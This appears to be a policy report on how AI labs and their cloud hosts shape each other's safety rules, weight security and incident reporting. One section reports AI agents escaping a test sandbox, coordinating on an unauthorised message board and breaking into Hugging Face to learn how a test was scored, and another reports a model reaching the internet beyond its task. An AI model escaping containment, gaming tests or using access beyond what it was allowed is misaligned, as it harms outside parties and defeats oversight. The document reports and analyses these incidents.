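A review can go further when the reviewer controls the training. With Grok, Microsoft could start only at the filters, but with its own MAI-Image models it could start with the training data. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the MAI-Image team removed explicit violence and child abuse imagery from that data. The team tested the model before and after adding filters, then made the filters stricter about pictures of children, even though this blocked some harmless requests.

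A filter can also leave a weak model much less safe than others on the same platform. Suppose Grok gives 30 harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests, another model gives 10, and the same filter catches nine in ten from each. Customers would see three harmful answers from Grok and one from the other model. Both would be much safer than before, but customers would still see three times as many harmful answers from Grok.

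The repeated warnings are further evidence that xAI did not adopt Microsoft's standards. If Microsoft's red team had taught xAI how to train a safer model in the summer of 2025, Grok 4.3 should have compared better with its competitors. But the findings are relative, so Grok may have improved while other labs' models improved just as fast.

The best evidence that xAI adopted some of Microsoft's safety norms is its safety report on Grok 4. xAI published the report in August 2025, a month after releasing the model, while Microsoft was still reviewing it. Microsoft had a reason to want the report, because its catalogue page sends customers there. Such a report also takes little effort to produce and is available to everyone who uses Grok, on any platform. But researchers at rival labs were publicly pressing xAI too, and neither company has said that Microsoft's review prompted the report. It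 is plausible that Microsoft asked for it, but it is impossible to tell whether a request affected xAI's decision to publish.

Microsoft, then, mostly added safeguards to the models it sold. A bank that builds a customer service bot on Foundry gets a safer Grok by default than it would from xAI, which can protect the bank's customers even if xAI hasn't changed its own practices. But a developer who dislikes the safeguards can go to xAI instead, which was also cheaper in 2025. Microsoft charged $5.50 per million input tokens (word fragments) for Grok 4 with the filter included, while xAI charged $3.

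The safeguards vary even within Microsoft. Microsoft's *More choice, more flexibility* explains that in Copilot Studio, xAI runs Grok on its own systems and under its own terms. Microsoft says it evaluated the model first, and an organisation's administrator has to switch it on. But Microsoft describes the fixed safety prompt as a feature of its own deployment, so the prompt may not apply in Copilot Studio. On Foundry, Microsoft says customers are required to use the filter, while xAI calls it "optional" in its guide and suggests adjusting the thresholds if it blocks too much. The software probably lets customers do this, whatever the terms require.

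Rules also pass from the lab to the host's customers. Microsoft's terms for Foundry require customers who use Grok to follow xAI's acceptable-use policy, and give xAI the right to enforce it against them directly. Black Forest Labs, a German company that makes image models, goes further with a flow-down clause, which requires Microsoft's customers to bind their own users to similar terms and cut off anyone who breaks them. A marketplace can evidently pass a lab's detailed safety rules on to people the lab has never dealt with, but it is much less clear that it can impose such rules on the lab itself.

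### Leverage, enforcement and what outsiders can check

US government backing gave Microsoft more power over G42. G42 could have rented from another American cloud company, but that company would have needed the same licences. Refusing the conditions would therefore have cut G42 off not just from Microsoft but from most of the world's best chips. In the earlier model, *L* was very large and *p* depended on the US government as well as Microsoft, so a host acting alone cannot reproduce this leverage.

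xAI had other ways to sell Grok. It had its own website, its own service for developers and the users of X. At launch Oracle also sold Grok 4, although Amazon did not, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft adds Grok 4 to Azure AI Foundry following cautious trials*. Microsoft offered something valuable, which was direct access to large companies that already buy from it, but xAI could live without it. Microsoft also wanted to be known as the place where businesses can find every leading model, which made it awkward to leave one out.

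Refusing Grok, however, would have cost Microsoft only a little revenue from one model among hundreds, whereas SpaceX would lose billions of dollars by evicting Anthropic. A marketplace review is therefore one of the few safety conditions that a host can afford to enforce often. Microsoft says it reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features of all kinds in the year to June 2026, but its account of those reviews does not include how many it turned down.

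Fear of liability seems to determine which models get this treatment. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note*, the company evaluates the models it sells itself on Foundry, but not those that other companies, including Anthropic, sell there. Customers are supposed to test both kinds themselves. A rule based on danger would more naturally start with the most capable models, regardless of who sells them.

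Outsiders can check Microsoft's work on Grok fairly well. The warnings and the benchmark scores behind them are public. A researcher with accounts at both companies could also send the same dangerous requests to xAI's Grok and to Microsoft's to measure how much the safeguards help. No such test is possible for G42. An outsider would need to see its customer records, and would first have to find out what the agreement requires G42 to record.

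## Rules that moved from AI labs to their hosts

Microsoft put filters and warnings around Grok without visibly changing how xAI builds it. Some safety rules have moved in the opposite direction, from AI labs to the companies that supply their computing power. Anthropic and OpenAI each published a frontier safety framework more than a year before Amazon or Microsoft did. Anthropic also writes rules that Amazon's and Google's customers must follow when they use Claude, and has made security promises it can keep only with its hosts' help.

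### Who published a framework first

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed these frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by the end of 2025, checking each for nine elements, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and conditions for halting development. The table covers the companies most relevant here.

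| Company | First framework | Main source of compute at the time | METR's elements, out of nine | Lists automated AI research as a risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Google and Amazon | 9 | yes |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Microsoft | 9 | yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Google | 9 | yes |
| Amazon | February 2025 | its own | 8 | yes |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | its own | 9 | yes |
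| Meta | February 2025 | its own | 9 | no |
| G42 | February 2025 | its own and Microsoft | 9 | no |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | mostly its own | 6 | no |

Anthropic (2026) says its policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took about three months and Google DeepMind took eight. OpenAI neither rented machines to Anthropic nor rented any from it, so the faster response came from a company that was only a competitor. Google did host Anthropic, which makes it the most likely case of a host following its customer. But Google DeepMind had its own safety researchers, and by the time it published its framework, four days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, it also had OpenAI's example.

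The Seoul summit explains the timing of Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks better than their hosting of OpenAI and Anthropic does. The companies that promised frameworks there also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks (UK government, 2024). Amazon and Microsoft published their frameworks in the month they were due. So did Meta, which rented no machines to OpenAI or Anthropic. Naver, Cohere and Magic, three smaller developers that hosted neither lab, also published frameworks after the summit.

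All twelve companies in METR's comparison signed the Seoul commitments, some of them after the summit. Oracle and CoreWeave, which host OpenAI, did not sign and are not among the twelve. Hosting OpenAI evidently did not lead them to write a framework, though they train no frontier models and would have had little to put in one. Signing did not always lead to a framework either, since METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

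The labs still had some influence on their hosts, because the Seoul text's requests to companies largely matched what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing. Both labs had set thresholds, tied safeguards to them, and said when they would stop. But the idea reached Amazon and Microsoft through governments, and probably would have even if every lab had owned its own data centres.

Since then, laws have made the frameworks compulsory for the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to write, publish and follow one. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which means it could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The EU's AI Act places similar duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.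 Those that sign its code of practice must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Both laws apply to a host only as a developer of its own models, and neither makes it responsible for a tenant's framework.

### Whether hosts copied their own tenants

The wording of the frameworks can be more informative than their dates. The comparison is fairly clean in February 2025, because Microsoft did not yet host Anthropic and Amazon did not yet host OpenAI. If hosts learn from the labs they host, Microsoft's framework should resemble OpenAI's and Amazon's should resemble Anthropic's.

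The clearest trace of a lab's norm in its host's own policy is in Microsoft's framework, which resembles OpenAI's. It grades each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels that OpenAI used in December 2023. In Microsoft's framework, a model reaches the critical level for weapons if it greatly helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat". OpenAI's critical level uses the same phrase with the word "vector" added. Microsoft's staff had almost certainly read OpenAI's framework. They could have done so even if Microsoft had not hosted OpenAI, since the text was public, but the two companies had also been reviewing new models together on the Deployment Safety Board.

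Amazon's framework draws less on Anthropic's. Amazon and Anthropic list the same three risks (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and automated AI research), but OpenAI and Microsoft list roughly the same three. Amazon calls its limits "Critical Capability Thresholds", which sounds like a mixture of Anthropic's "Capability Thresholds" and Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". METR also found no condition for halting development in Amazon's framework, although Anthropic's had one. On METR's nine elements, Meta's framework is closer to Anthropic's than Amazon's is.

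The last column of the table fits the idea of tenant influence a little better. All five companies that had a big hosting relationship with a rival list automated AI research as a risk, while Meta, G42 and xAI do not. But Magic lists it too, and G42 omits it despite its partnership with Microsoft. With so few companies, this pattern could easily be chance.

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same twelve companies and found that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would get 54 percent, three times the median. Good practice evidently doesn't spread quickly between these companies, whether or not they share data centres.

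Anthropic's policy has since moved a little closer to Amazon's. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still promises delays in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace. This argument is about competition, and nothing suggests that Amazon asked for the change.

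### How Anthropic's rules reach its hosts' customers

Labs have a more direct influence on what a host's customers may do. A business that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI has an account with Amazon or Google, but it must also accept Anthropic's terms. These work as a flow-down clause, holding the business and its own users to Anthropic's usage policy. If a bank builds a chatbot on Bedrock, the bank has to answer for what its customers do with Claude. The host's own AI rules also apply, so the business has to satisfy whichever rule is stricter.

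Enforcement depends heavily on the host. Amazon runs its own automated checks for abuse on Bedrock, and it has told customers that the companies whose models it sells cannot see their prompts or the models' answers. New customers must describe their intended use on a form that Amazon shares with Anthropic. After that, Amazon is in a much better position to notice a violation, and it controls the customer's account.

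Rule-breaking customers brought in $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If 20 to 25 percent of that came through hosts, in line with the hosts' share of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, it would be roughly $340 million to $575 million. Rule-breakers may well be less common on marketplaces, since the big clouds mostly serve established businesses. Anthropic may also notice fewer of them there.

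Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes an extreme case, in which the company did not monitor how customers used one of its models. The model, Claude Gov, refuses fewer requests related to national security. Anthropic offers it through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, and users must have at least a Secret clearance and work on an accredited network. A usage policy can still formally bind these customers, but Anthropic would have to rely on somebody else to report a breach.

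Safeguards built into the service are more reliable than a written policy. Anthropic requires a set of protections called ASL-3 for its stronger models, including classifiers that check requests and answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. It sells those models through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and Jason Clinton, its deputy head of information security, has said that it makes no exception for them. If that is right, a host that sells these Claude models also delivers Anthropic's safeguards to its customers, even if its own safety team would have chosen different ones.

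However, classifiers can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary of Anthropic's next assessment, describes a gap from May 2025 to April 2026, when about 50,000 people who rated Claude's answers for outside vendors used it without the classifiers that block biological weapons content. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no worrying misuse. But it had missed the gap in a programme it ran itself, and a similar gap on a host's system would probably be even harder for it to spot.

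Anthropic may soon ask more of its hosts. According to rud.is, it is moving towards keeping records of requests to its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. When customers use the models through a marketplace, the host normally holds those records, so Anthropic would have to persuade Amazon and Google to keep or share them. Both have told customers that their data stays private. A host that agreed would be changing its own practice because of Anthropic's safety rule, whereas passing on a usage policy doesn't require such a change.

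None of this applies to the hosts' own models. An Amazon customer who switches from Claude to Nova, Amazon's model, is no longer subject to Anthropic's policy or classifiers.

### Protecting a model on someone else's machines

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the lab's classifiers or monitoring. Eleven of the twelve companies that METR compared have therefore promised to protect their weights. A lab that runs its model on rented machines can keep that promise only if the host's buildings, staff and software are secure too.

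Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company to being highly protected against most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorists and "corporate espionage teams", when its models needed the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic also had to document how those models would meet the standard in a partner's environment, even if the partner had different safeguards. Anthropic is responsible for this documentation, but only the hosts can supply much of the evidence. No public document shows what they agreed to provide.

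The hosts' own frameworks suggest that they have not simply adopted Anthropic's standard. For a model that gives modest help with weapons of mass destruction, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 on a five-step security scale from the research institute RAND. Level 2 is meant to stop professional but opportunistic attackers. Level 3 adds organised crime groups, which Anthropic says it protects Claude against. Microsoft encrypts the weights of its own high-risk models and aims to protect them against most cybercrime groups and insiders, which is closer to Anthropic's standard. Google's data centres may well be more secure than its framework recommends, and neither Google nor Microsoft has said whether it protects Claude in the same way as its own models.

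In the February report, Anthropic listed ten of its security controls. Several work through the host's systems, such as rules on where files can be stored and limits on how fast data can leave. The speed limits help because a large model's weights take up terabytes. At 100 megabits per second, a thief would need about 44 hours to copy two terabytes, which gives somebody time to notice. But these controls mainly stop Anthropic's own staff and outsiders with stolen passwords, and do much less against a host employee who can open the machine.

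### The dispute over host insiders

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there that this weakness probably put Anthropic in breach of its policy. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* says that Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, and that this promise covers the companies that host Claude. Amazon and Google sold Claude in so many regions, he reasoned, that the weights had to be in a large number of ordinary data centres. If a senior executive at either company ordered the weights stolen, its staff could get physical access to the machines, alter the access logs and read the weights out of memory, and Anthropic would have little means of checking. Habryka thought this arrangement conflicted with the policy's text but was not especially reckless.

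Clinton replied that Anthropic extended its ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deployed models, and that he could not discuss particular partners. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the policy did not cover the threat Habryka described, because in May 2025 Anthropic had excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have, or can request, standing access to systems that process the weights. Both replies can be true if Anthropic applies the same protections in every environment and those protections don't cover such insiders.

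Habryka and Karnofsky then disagreed about whether an Amazon employee can be an insider at Anthropic. Habryka thought most readers would take "insider" to mean Anthropic's staff and perhaps its contractors. By his reading of Karnofsky's definition, the exclusion covered 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. Habryka answered that authorisation didn't matter, because the policy referred to access to the machines. Karnofsky conceded that he didn't know why Anthropic had worded it that way and said he would push for a clearer version.

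Habryka makes the stronger argument about the wording. A reader who sees "corporate espionage teams" on a list of threats would not guess that it excludes three of the world's largest technology companies, two of which were already building competing frontier models. Karnofsky is more persuasive about the danger, because he was mainly worried about terrorists and other small groups obtaining a model, and a theft by Google would do little to help them.

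Max Hodak, who founded the brain-implant company Science, told Habryka that stealing Claude would be a felony and that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain. Habryka asked him to imagine that 30 percent of Microsoft's value depended on having the best model and that stealing Claude raised its chance of having the best model by ten percentage points. The theft would then be worth 3 percent of Microsoft's value. With a one in ten chance of getting caught, the theft would be profitable unless discovery wiped out more than 30 percent of that value.

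That calculation leaves out the executives, who would risk prison for a gain that went mostly to shareholders, and what the host would lose as Anthropic's shareholder and infrastructure provider. Habryka estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would think an attempt worthwhile within a year, which still looks high given those incentives.

Anthropic widened the exclusion in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the ASL-3 standard. According to its list of revisions, the policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic may have realised that it could not keep its promise on its hosts' premises, although its own engineers posed much the same problem. In either case, it narrowed the promise, and there is no public sign that it got its hosts to close the gap.

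Later documents have not settled who counts as an insider. In February 2026 Anthropic kept almost the same definition, without mentioning hosts' staff. By August, according to rud.is, it acknowledged that no frontier developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and that its own exposure grew as it added computing power at providers with uneven security. Using many hosts adds to the risk because it puts copies of Claude in more places.

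Anthropic's policy gives it two ways to press hosts for better security. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive, reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy and could object before Anthropic signs one. Anthropic also recommends much stronger security across the industry once models can automate AI research. It says developers under a credible shared safety regime would not have to treat each other as threats to their weights. No such regime exists yet, so by this reasoning Anthropic should plan for the possibility that Google, Microsoft or SpaceX will try to take Claude's weights.

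Better hardware could reduce how much a lab has to trust its host. Anthropic has published a design in which model weights stay encrypted until they reach a sealed part of the machine that even the machine's owner cannot read. Habryka took this as a sign that ordinary data centres did not yet work that way. Only hosts can install this hardware, so a tenant that insisted on it would change how its host runs its data centres, and other tenants could benefit too.

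### Claude in Musk's data centre

Habryka was writing about hosts that own part of Anthropic. Six months later, Anthropic rented Colossus 1 from SpaceX to answer Claude subscribers' requests, so Claude's weights must be on the machines there, at least in encrypted form.

Neither company appears to have explained publicly how Anthropic protects them. Clinton's assurance about cloud environments came before the lease. Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (July 2026) reported that Musk had sworn not to sabotage Anthropic. The promise may be sincere, but an outside auditor can't verify it, and it doesn't cover a SpaceX engineer acting alone.

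The rent Anthropic pays SpaceX offers some protection, because it gives SpaceX as much reason not to steal from Anthropic as not to evict it. That reason will weaken if the lease looks likely to end in 2027. Anthropic would then also have to make sure that no usable copy of Claude remained on machines SpaceX might want for Grok, and nobody outside the two companies knows whether the contract lets Anthropic check.

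## Incident reporting after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

A lab that rents computing power has few ways to check what the host company does with the machines that hold its models. The host may learn that a model has misbehaved on those machines only if the lab reports it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and datasets for others to download. Within three weeks, OpenAI had told Hugging Face, a software supplier, government authorities, outside investigators and the public. There is no public record that it told any of its hosts.

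### What happened

OpenAI had turned off its models' safeguards against hacking so that it could measure how well they could hack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, also took part. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and got into parts of Hugging Face's internal systems between 11 and 13 July.

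OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The AI safety group METR sent investigators to OpenAI's offices, joined by a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

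The day before OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face break-in, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Anthropic had a similar case in April, when a researcher set an early Mythos model the task of escaping from a sealed-off computer and sending a message. The model did so, then went further than asked and reached the wider internet.

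More cases came out after July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents in which their systems accessed other organisations' live systems without authorisation. It also cited a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. California later alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

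### Who learned of the break-in, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and the running statement OpenAI (2026) began on 21 July. The entry for 16 July comes from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The information about OpenAI's contact with the authorities comes from KQED, which cites Bloomberg.

| Date in 2026 | Who found out | What they learned |
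|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | a team at OpenAI | agents were using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call security staff | agents were probing its research network; staff advised that the test could continue |
| 6 July | JFrog, a software supplier | OpenAI had found a flaw in its product |
| by 16 July | law enforcement and the public | an unknown attacker had broken into Hugging Face |
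| 20 July | Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | the public | OpenAI's agents were responsible |
| by late July | law enforcement and other government authorities | OpenAI's account, which is not public |
| by 28 July | owners of some other online services | agents had used accounts there; OpenAI was still sending notices |
| 29 July | METR and Redwood Research | records of what the agents did and why |
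| unknown | OpenAI's compute hosts | no known notice apart from the public announcement |

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to find out whether the hack had exposed its data. Two days later, an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that connected those agents to the hack.

A strict reporting clause would therefore have done little for OpenAI's hosts. If a contract had given OpenAI 24 hours to report an attack on an outsider, the 24 hours would have started on 20 July, and the hosts would have heard at about the same time as everybody else. To give them a useful warning, the clause would have had to cover earlier signs of trouble. On 5 July, six days before the break-in, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of a piece of software in its research environment. It took that software offline and fixed some weaknesses, then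 resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. A host informed on 5 July could at least have asked why it was safe to continue.

The outside investigators could not examine whom OpenAI had told about the incident. OpenAI limited their review to events between 26 June and 13 July and excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. It could also redact anything not already public, though METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted in the text.

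METR took no payment, but it depended on OpenAI for access. Wijk and colleagues said they worried that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry had affected their judgement calls during editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. A lab that controls access to the evidence can influence its investigators, much as a host can influence a tenant.

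### Whether any host responded

OpenAI's large hosts include Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave. None of them appears to have said publicly that OpenAI notified it, or that it asked OpenAI questions, suspended any work or changed its terms. When OpenAI described its initial response, it named Hugging Face and JFrog among the companies it worked with, but no cloud provider. It later told CNBC that it had "notified affected organizations", which could include a host.

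A private notice could easily have left no public trace. Suppose there was an even chance that OpenAI told at least one host before 21 July, and a 10 percent chance that outsiders would have heard about it if so. By the earlier formula for silent documents, hearing nothing lowers the chance of a notice only to about 47 percent. A host that cut off OpenAI's research machines would have attracted much more attention. If there was a 10 percent chance of such a suspension, and an 80 percent chance that outsiders would have heard about it, hearing nothing lowers the chance of a suspension to about 2 percent. These are guesses, but the lack of news is much better evidence against a suspension than against a private notice.

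California's lawsuit may reveal more. According to Smalley, the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas partly with redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about security incidents. Any letter OpenAI wrote to a host could be among them.

Microsoft could once ask about new models through the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. But the board reviewed models before release, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage. Even if the board still meets, it probably would not have reviewed this test.

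One cloud company, Modal, did comment publicly, although it is not known to rent machines to OpenAI. The agents had taken over an application that a customer was running on Modal and used it as a base for the attack. Modal said its own infrastructure "was not compromised in any way" (Fortune, 2026). Cloud customers most want to hear that assurance, and it also put the responsibility on the customer who had left the application open to anyone.

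Musk has claimed that SpaceX could take back its computers if a tenant's AI harmed humanity. There is no public sign that SpaceX invoked that right in response to Anthropic's systems getting into other organisations' networks. By late October, the monthly value of its lease to Anthropic had more than doubled. The companies may have agreed on the expansion before Anthropic disclosed the intrusions, so it doesn't prove that SpaceX was unconcerned. But if SpaceX took the condition seriously, it had good reason to ask what happened, and neither company has said that SpaceX did.

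### When OpenAI would have had to tell its host

Cloud contracts usually treat incidents as account and infrastructure security issues. OpenAI's contracts are private, but San Francisco Compute's published terms give a rough idea of how an incident-reporting clause would apply. They require customers to report unauthorised access to their accounts.

| Event | Report to the host? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
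| 5 July: OpenAI finds that agents control software in its research environment | doubtful | OpenAI ran the software itself, so the host's account might not be affected |
| 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face | probably not | the systems belonged to another company |
| 19 July: agents gain control of part of OpenAI's cloud environment | probably | they used OpenAI's credentials for cloud services without permission |
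| Hypothetical: agents get into the host's own systems | almost certainly | the host's infrastructure is compromised |

The clause would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it probably would have covered the events of 19 July, which did much less harm to outsiders. On that day agents obtained credentials for several of OpenAI's cloud services and created new connections to the internet, which could have exposed part of its internal systems. OpenAI had plainly not authorised this access, although it might argue that the access was not unauthorised because the agents were its own. A host would want to know about such an intrusion whether the intruder was a person or a program.

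The host may already have had some evidence, because the agents were changing services in a public cloud and cloud companies normally log such changes. But the logs would not show that a model had ignored the limits of a test. Even a proper security notice could have covered only the stolen credentials and rebuilt machines, leaving the host unaware of the safety problem behind the breach.

Acceptable-use rules like Fluidstack's ban on permitting unauthorised access to other people's computers would cover the attack on Hugging Face better. But Fluidstack's policy does not require customers to report their own violations, so the host would still have had to learn of the attack from the news.

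### What the law required

Incident laws written for AI require the developer to report to the government. Under California's SB 53, a developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statutory text published by Counsel Stack. The deadline is shorter when people's lives are at risk.

The break-in did not qualify as a reportable incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explained that losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the break-in. KQED noted that the law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told state lawmakers that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

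If the Hugging Face break-in had qualified for reporting under SB 53, and OpenAI had discovered it on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after the public announcement. Reporting laws matter more for incidents that a company would otherwise keep to itself, such as the one involving the German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover that incident either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

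Another SB 53 duty fits OpenAI's research model better. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they propose. These summaries are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had warned the state about agents escaping from tests. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

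New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but it also covers only developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 1047, the California bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have put duties on compute providers as well.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Act's code of practice, which OpenAI signed, gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. These rules may not cover tests inside a lab. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers thought such tests fell under the law's exemption for research. That argument is stronger for the research model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. By October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4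 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

### What led OpenAI to change its practices

OpenAI made its first changes before any regulator had publicly demanded them. It began shutting down the hacking test after the alert on 19 July and blocked it completely the next day. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. Fifteen state attorneys general sent a letter telling OpenAI to preserve its records in early August, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026), and Alabama announced its subpoena on 24 August. Hugging Face's disclosure had more influence than regulators at this stage, because it showed that what looked like an internal problem was an attack on a named victim who had already called the police.

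The cause of the later changes is less clear. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI would pause some of its training for two weeks. By then OpenAI faced questions from several states, but it also had weeks of alarming evidence about its own models. The plan it published eight days later drew on METR's findings and on advice from CrowdStrike, a security company. OpenAI said it would monitor its models' written reasoning much more widely and aim to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. It estimated that this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

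In a second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November safety plan. The plan also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its next use. OpenAI presents the pause and the safety cases as its own decisions. But California was already investigating, and a safety case is also useful to a company that expects to explain itself to a court or regulator.

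California also had some influence through OpenAI's board. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the break-in, and the committee's veto over releases is part of OpenAI's agreement with the state's attorney general. In November the attorney general sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The suit asks a court to order changes at OpenAI, but it came too late to explain the summer's measures or the September pause.

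METR probably had the most specific influence on incident reporting. Soon after the break-in, it urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder. OpenAI brought METR in the same month, and in November said it had created a framework for identifying and disclosing more cases of misalignment, meaning models acting against their developers' intentions. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also asked the state to strengthen SB 53. A stronger law would bind OpenAI's competitors too.

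No public evidence connects any of these changes to a host. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents that summer, and Meta has large data centres of its own, so pressure from a shared host is a poor explanation for the new openness. All three companies faced publicity and the threat of investigation.

In its August plan, OpenAI says it will clarify who decides about "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate". The plan doesn't specify whether a host counts as an affected party when an agent uses the host's machines to attack someone else.

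## Hosts that cut off customers

No host is known to have penalised OpenAI for the Hugging Face break-in, but cloud companies sometimes cut off customers for breaking their rules. The table compares three well-documented cases, in which the customers were an image-generation site, an Israeli military intelligence unit and a social network.

| | OctoML and Civitai (2023) | Microsoft and Unit 8200 (2025) | Amazon and Parler (2021) |
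|---|---|---|---|
| Rule invoked | "safe and responsible use of AI", with no clause named | ban on mass surveillance of civilians | ban on "illegal, harmful, or offensive" use |
| Who exposed the problem | journalists with leaked messages | journalists | people who reported posts to Amazon |
| Time to cut-off | 4 days after the article | 50 days after the article | 4 days after the Capitol riot, following weeks of complaints |
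| Next host | possible replacement within days | reportedly planned to use Amazon | back online after about five weeks |
| Change in conduct | some new filters, added before the host acted | none known | stricter moderation, mainly on iPhones |

### OctoML and Civitai

Civitai is a website where people share image-generating AI models and use them to make pictures. In 2023 it relied on a start-up called OctoML, which received users' prompts and generated images on servers it rented from Amazon.

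On 5 December, the technology news site 404 Media published leaked internal messages from OctoML. People at the company had said that some images it was generating for Civitai "could be categorized as child pornography", but OctoML had decided to keep working with Civitai. According to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*, OctoML at first indicated that it would continue even after the article appeared. It added a filter that blocked all sexually explicit images, then ended the relationship on 9 December.

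Civitai had already changed some of its own rules. The day the article came out, it began blocking prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. It also began automatically adjusting requests with mature themes to keep children out of the images. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reported that the celebrity block still missed some famous people. OctoML may have asked for these changes privately, but the timing suggests that Civitai was mainly reacting to the article.

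Civitai resisted the stricter rule that came from its host. It told users to complain to OctoML about the filter and said it was looking for a provider "who believes in the open source way". By Saturday it had found a possible replacement and told users that explicit images might return the next day.

Civitai still grew into a very large service after losing OctoML. A later host, RunPod, advertises that Civitai's users trained 868,069 small custom models on its machines in one month. RunPod also says that Civitai generates 50 million images a month on other companies' infrastructure.

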